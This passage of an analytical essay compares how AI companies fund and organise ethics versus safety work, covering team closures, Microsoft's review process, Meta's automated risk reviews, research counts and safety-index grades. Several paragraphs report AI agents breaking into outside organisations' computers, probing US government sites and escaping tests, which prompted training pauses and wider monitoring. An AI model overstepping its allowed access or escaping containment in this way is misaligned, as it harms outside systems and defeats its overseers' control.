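The best-known successes of responsible-AI teams, such as Twitter's decision to drop its image-cropping tool, have been small. Neither Twitter nor Microsoft is known to have interrupted its main line of development on an ethics team's advice. Other ethics teams may have stopped larger projects without public knowledge, since companies seldom announce products they decide not to build.

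Some companies have withdrawn large products over ethical concerns. In November 2021 Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing society's concerns about the technology and a lack of clear rules. The shutdown permanently changed a working product and affected far more users than OpenAI's pauses. But Facebook had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the technology, so the threat of further legal trouble may have mattered more than advice from its ethics staff.

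The comparison is also a little unfair to ethics teams. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and a company can't easily carry on as before after that. Bias usually causes harm gradually, through many decisions about loans, jobs or search results, and few of the people affected know that software was responsible, so an ethics team rarely has a single event that would make a halt look unavoidable.

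### Who or what caused the pauses

OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down in August. The break-in was probably the initial reason. If the two-week pause had ended by the time the company announced it on 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI decided that Astra might be critical. The company told reporters that its safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had underscored their urgency.

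The Preparedness Framework still mattered because it had committed OpenAI to stop at a certain level of danger before anyone knew which model would reach it. The Preparedness team wrote the first version in 2023, and OpenAI applied the framework to Astra about a week after reportedly closing the team. The rule may have protected safety better than the team's place in the organisation did, although someone still had to run the tests and report the results to the people in charge.

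In September, the monitoring system that OpenAI had expanded in August detected the escape. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, the day of the escape. If that is accurate, it stopped work before the public knew about the escape, although the timing of the announcement suggests a reaction to bad publicity.

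A smaller halt in the summer also began with a problem inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. A limited group of staff tried it and saw failures that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests and improved its monitoring before letting some of them use the model again. This shows that the company did not always wait for an attack on an outsider before stopping.

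Regulators seem to have played a smaller part. Members of Congress were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI did not say that any official had ordered a pause, and President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The company may have hoped that pausing voluntarily would make new laws less likely. It would have had less reason to pause if nobody in government had been threatening to act.

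Supporters of the deadlines view can still say that OpenAI's pauses were short and left its existing products on sale. They can add that by late summer another break-in might have harmed OpenAI more than losing two weeks of training, especially with investors about to examine the company, so pausing served both safety and the business. That is plausible, but it changes the view, because product deadlines did not simply override safety if they gave way whenever an accident threatened the business.

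Anthropic has also reacted to accidents. In August it said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its models had also escaped from tests and reached outside computers. By late September, 北京商报 reported, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

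Some of OpenAI's changes outlasted the pauses. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Safety staff got these measures after a series of alarming accidents, helped by an existing rule that required work to stop at a specified level of danger. Ethics staff at most AI companies have no such rule.

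## The view that ethics work moved into product teams

When Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI broke up teams, they said the work would continue elsewhere in the company, usually closer to the products. Google has explained its reorganisations similarly. If they are right, a list of closed teams is a poor measure of how much ethics work the companies do.

Their case starts with the weaknesses of central teams, one of which is their small size. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its peak, but employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). If 30 people had shared those reviews equally, each would have had to finish one every three working days. A central team also tends to see a product late, after engineers have chosen its data and design, and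 it can rarely change the code itself. The alternative is to write common rules and make each product group responsible for following them.

### Who does what at Microsoft

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, writes the company's rules and manages the network of employees who apply them. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the office picks a subject for a new rule after looking at new laws, past product reviews and incidents, then drafts the rule with researchers, engineers and lawyers. Meanwhile, an engineering team builds tools and writes technical instructions so that product teams get the rule together with a way to follow it.

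Each division has staff called responsible-AI champions, who help colleagues apply the rules, and a manager who keeps the process running. Above them, a corporate vice-president is accountable for the division's compliance. These vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In 2022 Montgomery named Scott as one of the executives in a hurry to ship OpenAI's models, so one of the council's leaders has a strong interest in fast launches.

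Microsoft has moved only part of its ethics work into product groups, and the office has kept the riskiest cases for central review. Employees must report any system that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A Sensitive Uses team then sets requirements for the project. The team received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, compared with 300 in 2023.

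### From a principle to a required step

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns six broad principles, such as fairness and accountability, into tasks. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published the second in 2022. In the second version, the first goal under accountability is an impact assessment for every AI system. Microsoft tells product teams to complete it early, typically while still deciding what the product is for, and then to go through it with reviewers. Each part of the company has its own procedure for choosing reviewers, so the first check may come from inside the team's own division.

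The team uses Microsoft's form to explain how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use. It then lists everyone with a stake in the system and the possible benefits and harms for each of them. A team building a tool to sort job applications, for instance, would have to consider the applicants as well as the employer who buys the software.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) follows Copilot for Security, a product that helps security analysts investigate attacks, through this process. While filling in the assessment with a champion's help, its developers saw that the product might count as a sensitive use and reported it early in development. The Sensitive Uses team agreed. One risk was that analysts would come across offensive material in the files they examined, but hiding that material could also hide evidence. The developers made the tool show it only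 when an analyst asked. They also reworded messages in the product to discourage users from trusting it too much.

Before a generative AI product launches, senior experts check the tests and safeguards and can add requirements. If they find gaps, they agree with the product team and its leaders on what to do next, which sounds more like negotiation than a veto.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. The new version adds requirements for particular situations. For example, developers of chatbots that remember their users must try to stop the chatbot from acting like a person and to help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it. Microsoft has evidently kept writing rules about ethical problems since it closed the ethics and society team.

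### What changed in the products

The best-known result came in 2022, when Microsoft withdrew a feature of its face-analysis service that was meant to recognise people's emotions. The company also decided to examine carefully every other system meant to infer emotional states, from faces or anything else (Microsoft, 2022). Under the Standard's Fit for Purpose goal, the company checks in advance whether a system is a valid way of doing what it is supposed to do. Emotion recognition has trouble passing this check because scientists disagree about how reliably a face reveals what someone feels.

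Microsoft withdrew a working feature, which is more impressive than writing a new policy document. But it did so in June 2022, four months before it cut the ethics and society team to seven people, so the withdrawal can't show that the system works as well without such a team. Microsoft also said that problems like this one had helped shape the Standard, so the rule may partly record a decision the company had already made.

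A later example is Phi-4, a family of small language models. Microsoft's testers found that a version that accepts speech guessed sensitive facts about speakers from their voices in 27% of test prompts, most often their personality or where they came from. An instruction telling the model not to guess cut the rate to 0.4%, but Microsoft released the model openly, so anyone who downloads it can leave out the instruction. The developers also compared how accurately the model transcribed speakers of different genders and ages, and found very small differences. Gender Shades had made much the same comparison for face analysis, but here a product team made it before release.

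The history of Bing Image Creator is less encouraging. The ethics and society team warned in 2022 that the tool could copy living artists. By 2026 the product included Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2 model, whose developers named violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. For the previous version, they had tightened the filter for images of children even though this would wrongly block some harmless pictures. Microsoft's account of this work does not mention artists.

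Other employees may deal with copyright. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers if copyright owners sue them over the output of its AI products, and to pay any damages. This protects the customers but does little for an artist whose style the model has copied. At least one of the old team's concerns, harm to artists, seems to have become a concern about legal risk to buyers when it moved.

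### OpenAI's only ethicist

OpenAI has gone further than Microsoft in spreading responsibility for ethics. Chloé Bakalar, previously chief ethicist at Meta, became OpenAI's AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had no replacement for her.

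A spokesperson said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams built ethical considerations into the models. Bakalar declined to comment, but she had recently told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on a single employee as its "moral centre".

Her remark supports OpenAI less than it seems to. In the same speech, she said her job was to lead this work, and she was warning colleagues not to leave it all to her. A company could follow that advice by hiring more ethicists or by training its engineers. The advice doesn't imply that a company can do without people whose main job is ethics.

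Bakalar's departure alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because many other executives left that year (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). The lack of a replacement is stronger evidence, especially since the Financial Times noted that AI developers had been hiring more ethicists and philosophers.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has shifted some of the responsibility from people to software. Until 2025, its employees did nearly all of its privacy and integrity reviews, checking, for example, whether a change to an app could harm children or spread misleading content. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). The plan covered updates to Meta's algorithms and new safety features.

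At Meta, a product team fills in a questionnaire and an AI system assesses the risks from the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. The system immediately decides whether the project can go ahead. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* reported that people can still review a risky project by hand, but not by default, and that Meta was considering handling questions of AI safety and child safety the same way.

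Meta told Fortune (2025) that it used technology for "low-risk decisions" and human experts for "novel or complex issues". It neither confirmed nor denied NPR's details. The plan could be reasonable if most of Meta's changes are small and routine, because reviewers could focus on the rest. But the system relies on answers from the product team, which wants to launch its product and may not recognise an unfamiliar danger. A former Meta executive warned that the company was "creating higher risks", according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025).

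Microsoft has also automated part of its process. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns the requirements the product must meet. Meta's system, unlike Microsoft's, can also approve the launch.

Meta said products in the European Union would still go through a separate review. EMARKETER attributed the exception to European requirements for company oversight, which suggests that the law protected human review better than Meta's own policy did. In October 2025 Meta laid off some employees in its risk organisation and told them automation had reduced the need for their jobs.

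### Whether anyone is in charge

An obvious objection is that nobody takes responsibility for ethics when everyone shares it. An engineer with a launch date and an occasional duty to think about harm will usually put the launch date first, because managers judge engineers on whether they meet it. Some harms also arise only from several products in combination. An image generator, a search engine and a social network might each pass their own review but together make fake photographs hard to avoid.

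When Microsoft announced that 400 people worked on responsible AI, the Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) similarly objected that almost half of them had only part-time or occasional duties and that "responsibility" covered a very wide range of topics.

Microsoft can reasonably reply that it treats computer security in much the same way. Every product team has to look for weaknesses in its own design, and central teams check whether it does. Few people would feel safer if the engineers left security entirely to a central team. Shared responsibility can also be clear, since each Microsoft division has a vice-president who must answer for its compliance.

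The comparison with security has limits. Outside attackers constantly look for security mistakes and sometimes expose them, whereas an applicant rejected by a biased system seldom finds out why. The accountable vice-presidents also have products to deliver, which gives them a reason to accept an optimistic assessment. The reply is therefore most convincing where independent specialists check the product groups' work. Microsoft has such specialists, including a team that attacks its AI systems to find faults and does not answer to the product groups. That team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. In its statement about Bakalar's work, OpenAI named neither an accountable executive nor anyone who checks the research teams' ethics work.

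### Signs of a move and signs of a cut

After a company closes a central ethics team, outsiders can look for four signs that the work has moved to other staff. Those staff should have enough time to do it, and a named person should be accountable for it. Someone responsible for ethics should be able to delay a release. The company should also keep publishing results, including some that embarrass it. If the company has cut the work, these signs should diminish even if the team's former members still work there.

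| Sign | Microsoft | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | More than 400 at the end of 2023, over half of them full-time | Most members of the two closed teams stayed, but some risk staff lost their jobs in 2025 | No dedicated ethicist after July 2026 |
| Named owner | Crampton, and a vice-president in each division | Its chief ethicist had left by August 2025 | None for ethics |
| Release authority | Experts can add requirements, and the rules forbid some uses | Under the 2025 plan, software approves most changes | None known for ethics |
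| Published results | Yearly reports, with more on activity than on outcomes | No known figures on the automated decisions | Has published tests for bias |

Microsoft's record appears mostly to fit the view that ethics work moved into product teams. After closing its ethics and society team, Microsoft reported that its responsible-AI "community" grew from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. More than half worked on responsible AI full-time, although some of the additional members were existing employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The Center for AI Policy estimated that the community was equivalent to about 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. Even on that sceptical estimate, it was ten times the size of the ethics and society team at its peak.

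Microsoft's latest report, from September 2026, gives no headcount for this community. The number of generative AI reviews rose from about 1,300 in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. If the staff did not grow, each review got about half as much of their time, though better tools may have made up some of the difference. Microsoft also did not publish how many reviews ended in a delay or a refusal. It did report that 99% of employees had completed a course that covers responsible AI, which only measures attendance.

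Microsoft's responsible-AI experts have some authority over releases. The company's rules forbid certain uses, including the "social scoring" of citizens that the European Union has banned. For other uses, the published descriptions suggest that the experts can demand changes, but leave unclear whether they can stop a launch when a senior executive disagrees.

The evidence suggests that Meta first moved its ethics work and then cut it back. The company said it would transfer most members of its two ethics teams to other groups, and it did. Automating the reviews is a different kind of change, because it gives employees in any group fewer chances to object. EMARKETER, citing The Information, reported that privacy teams might also lose their say in whether to delay a launch. If Meta did this, it took away authority the teams already had over releases, which is hard to reconcile with the view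 that ethics work moved closer to the products.

OpenAI had very little dedicated ethics work to move. Its research teams may well consider ethical questions under other names, but with no one named as responsible for them, outsiders can't tell who would notice if the teams stopped. The company has also divided its safety work among several teams, yet a few weeks after Heidecke left it was calling Saachi Jain its head of safety, while in August it still had no successor to Bakalar. This comparison within one company could support the view that companies favour safety over ethics, but it involves only two posts. The posts also differ, since the head of safety has teams to manage, whereas Bakalar was reportedly the only person at OpenAI doing her kind of work.

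## How much companies invest in each agenda

Companies that favour safety over ethics would presumably give safety work more people, money and computing power. They rarely publish what they spend on either, so outsiders have to rely on research papers, scattered staff figures and grades from independent experts. These measures conflict, partly because they are based on different boundaries between ethics and safety.

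### Company papers up to 2022

The largest count of companies' responsible-AI research mostly covers years when few companies had an alignment team. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) collected about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2022 by 1,771 companies with a US AI patent. They compared these with 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities, searching both sets for research on the ethical and social implications of AI.

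Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, only 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. Between 2018 and 2022, more than 250 companies presented work at each of ten leading general AI conferences, while 33, 28 and 6 did so at the three leading responsible-AI conferences, where ethics researchers meet. The general conferences are much bigger, so the share of papers with a company author is a fairer comparison. That share stayed at roughly 20% to 23% at the responsible-AI conferences but rose from 29% to 37% at the general ones.

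IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible-AI papers at much higher rates than the average company, comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible-AI conferences had a company author, and Google researchers contributed to ten of them. Google was therefore a leading publisher of ethics research in the period when Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs there.

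Company researchers also chose different subjects from academics. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 papers by company staff alone with about 10,400 by academics alone. The company papers more often dealt with technical problems, such as explaining a model's decisions, and less often with human rights or the environment. Company patents seldom cited responsible-AI research of any kind. This suggests that little of the research reached products, although an engineer can act on a finding about bias without patenting anything.

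The researchers sorted the papers in two ways, and neither can show whether companies published more on safety than on ethics. They trained a program on 930 papers from the three responsible-AI conferences and 6,425 other papers, then used it to classify the rest by abstract, title and place of publication. The program would probably have treated an alignment paper at a general conference as ordinary AI research. As a check, they also searched for more than 170 keywords chosen with the help of eight experts, but the list included "AI safety" and "value alignment", so it mixed the two agendas. Companies lagged behind universities by both methods.

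### Company papers from 2020 to 2025

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closer to a direct comparison. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of OpenAI's models, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, broadly defined, and assigned each to one of eight topics, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

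About 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues wrote that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". They blamed this on both commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry about existential risk. Their study provides the best numerical evidence that leading AI companies favour safety research.

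The statement about ethics and bias is probably too strong. The charts omit the number for any topic on which an institution had fewer than ten papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each had only 62 to 64 generative AI papers after the adjustment for co-authors, so any of them could have published several papers on bias without the charts showing a figure. Google accounted for nearly two-thirds of the companies' papers, so the totals mostly reflect Google's work.

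The choice of topics also makes ethics look small. The "ethics and bias" category covers discrimination and harm to marginalised groups, but privacy, misinformation and addictive products belong to other categories. Silva counted privacy loss as an ethics problem. The alignment category is broad and includes research on making a model functional and helpful, much of which simply produces a better chatbot. A paper that tests a model for bias could go under either testing or ethics, but not both. Moving such papers into the ethics category could narrow the gap considerably.

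The search terms also missed much of the research on face analysis, credit scoring and other older systems that ethics researchers have studied for years, because they picked up only papers that mentioned language models and related technology.

Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for risks that arise once people use a product, in areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of academic papers mentioned any of these risks. The gap was wider for some subjects, such as misinformation, on which the universities published 53 papers and the companies eight, although the universities had just over twice as many papers overall.

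Counting citations gives companies' alignment research even more weight, but the result can depend on a few papers. The citation data left out OpenAI's 2022 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers in the data had fewer than 18,000 combined.

Paper counts measure what a company chooses to publish, which may differ from what it studies. Google's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may have been withholding research from competitors. The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep ethics findings private, so published papers may understate companies' internal ethics work more than their safety work.

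### Staff

Staff numbers would be a more direct measure of investment, but the known figures are old and count different things.

| Company | Agenda | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it, and for when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ethics | "Hundreds" | Employees working on responsible AI | Google, February 2021 |
| Google | Safety | No number | – | – |
| Microsoft | Ethics | More than 400 | Members of its responsible-AI "community", over half of them full-time | Microsoft, end of 2023 |
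| Microsoft | Safety | No separate number | – | – |
| OpenAI | Ethics | 1, then none | Dedicated ethicists | A person familiar with the role, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety | About 30, then about 16 | People working on AGI safety | Kokotajlo, August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Ethics | No number | Societal Impacts team | – |
| Anthropic | Safety | No number | Alignment, interpretability, red-team and safeguards teams, among others | Anthropic, 2026 |
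| Meta | Ethics | About 24 | Responsible Innovation team only | Taylor, September 2022 |
| Meta | Safety | No number | A team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and an AI security team | Meta, 2026 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies with figures for both agendas, and it had far more safety researchers than ethicists. But the two figures are about two years apart, and OpenAI says that several of its research teams also work on ethics. Microsoft's total probably includes some safety work, since the company uses "responsible AI" for a wide range of subjects. Comparing Google's hundreds with OpenAI's 16 makes little sense because Google is much larger and has many more products to check.

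Several gaps in the table exist because companies did not answer a direct question. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked nine AI companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety research teams, and to distinguish work on the safety of current products from research on future risks. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of current products. The institute didn't ask about ethics staff.

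Information about money and computing power is scarcer still. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team is a rare exception. In its reply to the survey, OpenAI pointed to its connected non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. The resilience programme includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI did not say how the money would be divided between health and AI, so the commitment is of little use for estimating investment in either agenda.

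### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Their individual grades are confidential, and the published grade is the average. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the evidence came mainly from public documents and reporting. Four of the nine companies did not return the institute's survey.

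The index grades companies on current harms and on existential safety, which means preparation for the extreme risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It also grades them on risk assessment and safety frameworks, both of which are mainly about severe risks. The last two columns of the table convert the published letter grades into points on the institute's scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and average the three safety areas.

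| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Current harms, in points | Average of the three safety areas, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Meta | D− | F | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | C− | F | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| xAI | F | F | 0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | 0.7 | 0 |
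| Mistral | F | F | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the nine companies scored better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. The previous edition also gave every company a D or an F for existential safety, according to Kulp (2025). These grades seem at first to contradict the view that companies favour safety.

Counting all three safety areas removes most of the contradiction for American companies. OpenAI then scores equally on safety and current harms, Meta and xAI do better on safety, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind do better on current harms. The remaining large gaps are at Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative.

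The grade for current harms is also a poor measure of ethics work. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, which are standard tests of model behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Bias appears only as one part of some of these tests. The other indicators cover privacy, labels that identify AI-generated content, protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, the company's response to serious incidents, and military uses. One expert called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute concedes that the grade leaves out environmental harm and the concentration of power, among other things.

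Alignment researchers may be largely responsible for the better grades on current harms, because they train models to refuse harmful requests. Existential safety is an unsolved problem, so a company could spend heavily on it and still get a D. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", but the experts credited the three leading companies for their research record in this area, which suggests that low grades partly reflect how hard the problem is.

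The people who run the index and grade the companies probably affect the comparison too. The institute exists to reduce extreme risks, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who studies how to keep AI under human control, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Another member, Sneha Revanur, leads a youth organisation that campaigns for the ethical regulation of AI. A panel of mostly ethics researchers might have graded companies more harshly on current harms. The index is therefore more useful for comparing companies with one another than for comparing a company's record on the two agendas.

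### The claim that companies prefer ethics work

One could also argue the opposite of what Gebru and Whittaker claim: companies prefer ethics work because it protects their brand and helps them obey the law, while work on catastrophic risk stays small. Discrimination and misuse of personal data are already illegal in many countries, so a bank or an employer that uses AI has good reason to pay someone to look for them. Few such companies could cause a catastrophe with their software, and even fewer would have a use for an alignment team.

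Ethics commitments can also help with recruitment. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) gathered data on the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 companies. They argue that AI scientists strongly advocate responsible practices, and that companies adopt principles to compete for these scientists. Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence from patents that companies' responsible-AI papers may do more for their reputation or their dealings with regulators than for their products. Companies' interest in explaining how models reach decisions fits this, since regulators may demand such explanations.

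Safety work also appears to be small. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and four of the nine companies had not published a safety framework. Strauss and colleagues found very little company research on the safety of AI agents up to March 2025, sixteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although companies were already building many products around agents.

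Companies have also weakened some of their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Russell said that companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with adequate safety measures (Future of Life Institute). Even so, OpenAI paused some of its training that August without waiting for its competitors.

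The claim is probably right about most companies that use AI, which have legal and commercial reasons to work on bias but none to study superintelligence. It is less convincing about the few companies that build the most powerful models. If they valued ethics work for protecting their brand, Microsoft would have had reason to keep a team that warned it about a copyright dispute. Supporters could reply that Microsoft kept the office that writes its rules and closed the team that criticised particular products. On this view, companies like ethics work as long as it produces principles, compliance and good publicity. That is compatible with Gebru's complaint, because her paper offered Google none of those things.

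### What companies would have to disclose

The measures agree most clearly that companies publish little about the wider social effects of AI, such as its consequences for human rights or the environment. The counts up to 2022 and up to 2025 both suggest this. The measures conflict on the overall balance between safety and current harms. Recent papers suggest that the leading companies put more into safety, while the index gives most companies better grades for current harms. Both can be true if alignment research improves the behaviour of today's chatbots without solving how to control much more capable systems. The staff figures are too incomplete to resolve this conflict.

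Companies could settle much of the question of how much they invest in each agenda by answering the institute's question about safety staff every year and giving the same figures for ethics staff. They would have to count each person once, by main job, and separate full-time specialists from engineers with occasional ethics or safety duties. Because the totals depend on how ethics and safety are defined, a short description of each team's projects would let readers classify the work themselves. Figures going back to 2020 would also show whether safety teams grew as ethics teams closed, or whether companies began to hire for safety later.

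Spending figures would need more careful interpretation. Alignment researchers train and test large models, which takes a lot of computing power, while an ethics researcher may spend months interviewing people harmed by a product. A company could therefore spend ten times as much on safety as on ethics while employing the same number of people in each area.

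## Whether ethics staff can change what a company ships

Papers and staff numbers do not show whether ethics specialists change what their company sells. A company that closes its ethics team loses some research and advice. It also loses a check on its products if the team often changed them; otherwise, it launches much the same products as before.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who did this work between 2019 and 2023. Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners in late 2019, when many were still volunteers. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the four authors, later led Twitter's ethics team. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics, and on about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed practitioners between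 February and July 2023, while companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products. They asked separately whether ethics staff had established regular procedures and whether those procedures changed any products.

The interviews may over-represent people with a grievance and miss people with a lot to lose. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Ethics staff often told Ahlawat and colleagues that they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the conditions ethics staff work under than of how often they succeed.

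### Decoupling

Sociologists of organisations have long studied decoupling, the gap between official commitments and daily practice. Ali and colleagues explain it with the example of a school. The principal announces a reform but is rarely in the classroom, so the teachers may carry on as before. Or the teachers may adopt the new methods faithfully, but nobody checks whether the pupils learn more.

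Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to work that is done faithfully but doesn't produce results. A company can employ sincere specialists who audit its models and write careful reports, and still ship the same products. This decoupling doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, unlike "ethics washing", where companies hire ethicists for show, as critics often accuse them of doing. Most of the ethics staff in the study found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but those colleagues also had products to launch.

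### Why advice stops short of the product

Ethics staff seldom have the authority to decide whether a product is released. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining the work on a major launch with three months left and hearing, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another case, an ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product. The product team refused to restrict a feature it was keen to sell, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Some ethics staff thought this was how it should work, because product managers also had to consider cost and usefulness.

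Product managers control much of the time and money that ethics work needs, for example to replace flawed data behind a model. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) disputes the common view that product managers are the gatekeepers who make the critical decisions. They may have less freedom than ethics staff suppose, since Ali and colleagues found that senior leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Whether product managers or senior leaders decide, ethics staff have to persuade someone else to act.

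Launch dates limit what anyone can fix. Product teams usually work towards goals between two weeks and three months away, and many consult ethics staff only after training the model. By then it is too late to collect better data, so the ethics staff suggest filters and other quick repairs. One company compiled a list of blocked words before demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems. Some companies kept launch dates secret from the people who were supposed to review the products.

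Harms are also harder to measure than clicks or revenue. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked for a company that depended on keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the platform down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. James could not recall anyone showing this while he was there. Ethics staff sometimes lacked proper access to the product. One had to write a program to collect data from the company's own service because the product team had not provided a realistic way to test it.

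Staff without formal power depend on knowing the right people, and frequent reorganisations break up these relationships. James's team had three bosses during his three-month internship, and he couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some teams had little contact with the people they needed to influence.

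Companies may also discourage written warnings, since a memo can help prove that a company knew about a harm and sold the product anyway. The evidence for this is weaker. Google's lawyers softened the wording of a research paper, but Microsoft's ethics team did put its warning about Bing Image Creator in writing. Legal caution can also help ethics staff. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who calls a change a legal requirement can override executives, however much they disagree.

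Ethics staff took personal risks when they objected, because procedures did so little for them. One man, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, left a company where he had started the ethics work. He had realised that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he might have to become a whistleblower without protection. Others, many of whom mentioned Timnit Gebru, said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up. In earlier interviews by Rakova and colleagues, some people described stress from the work, and several had left their organisations within a year.

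### What gets through

According to Ahlawat and colleagues, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring does not interfere with a launch. One team built a fairness measure into its company's system for testing product changes, but could not make other teams act on the results.

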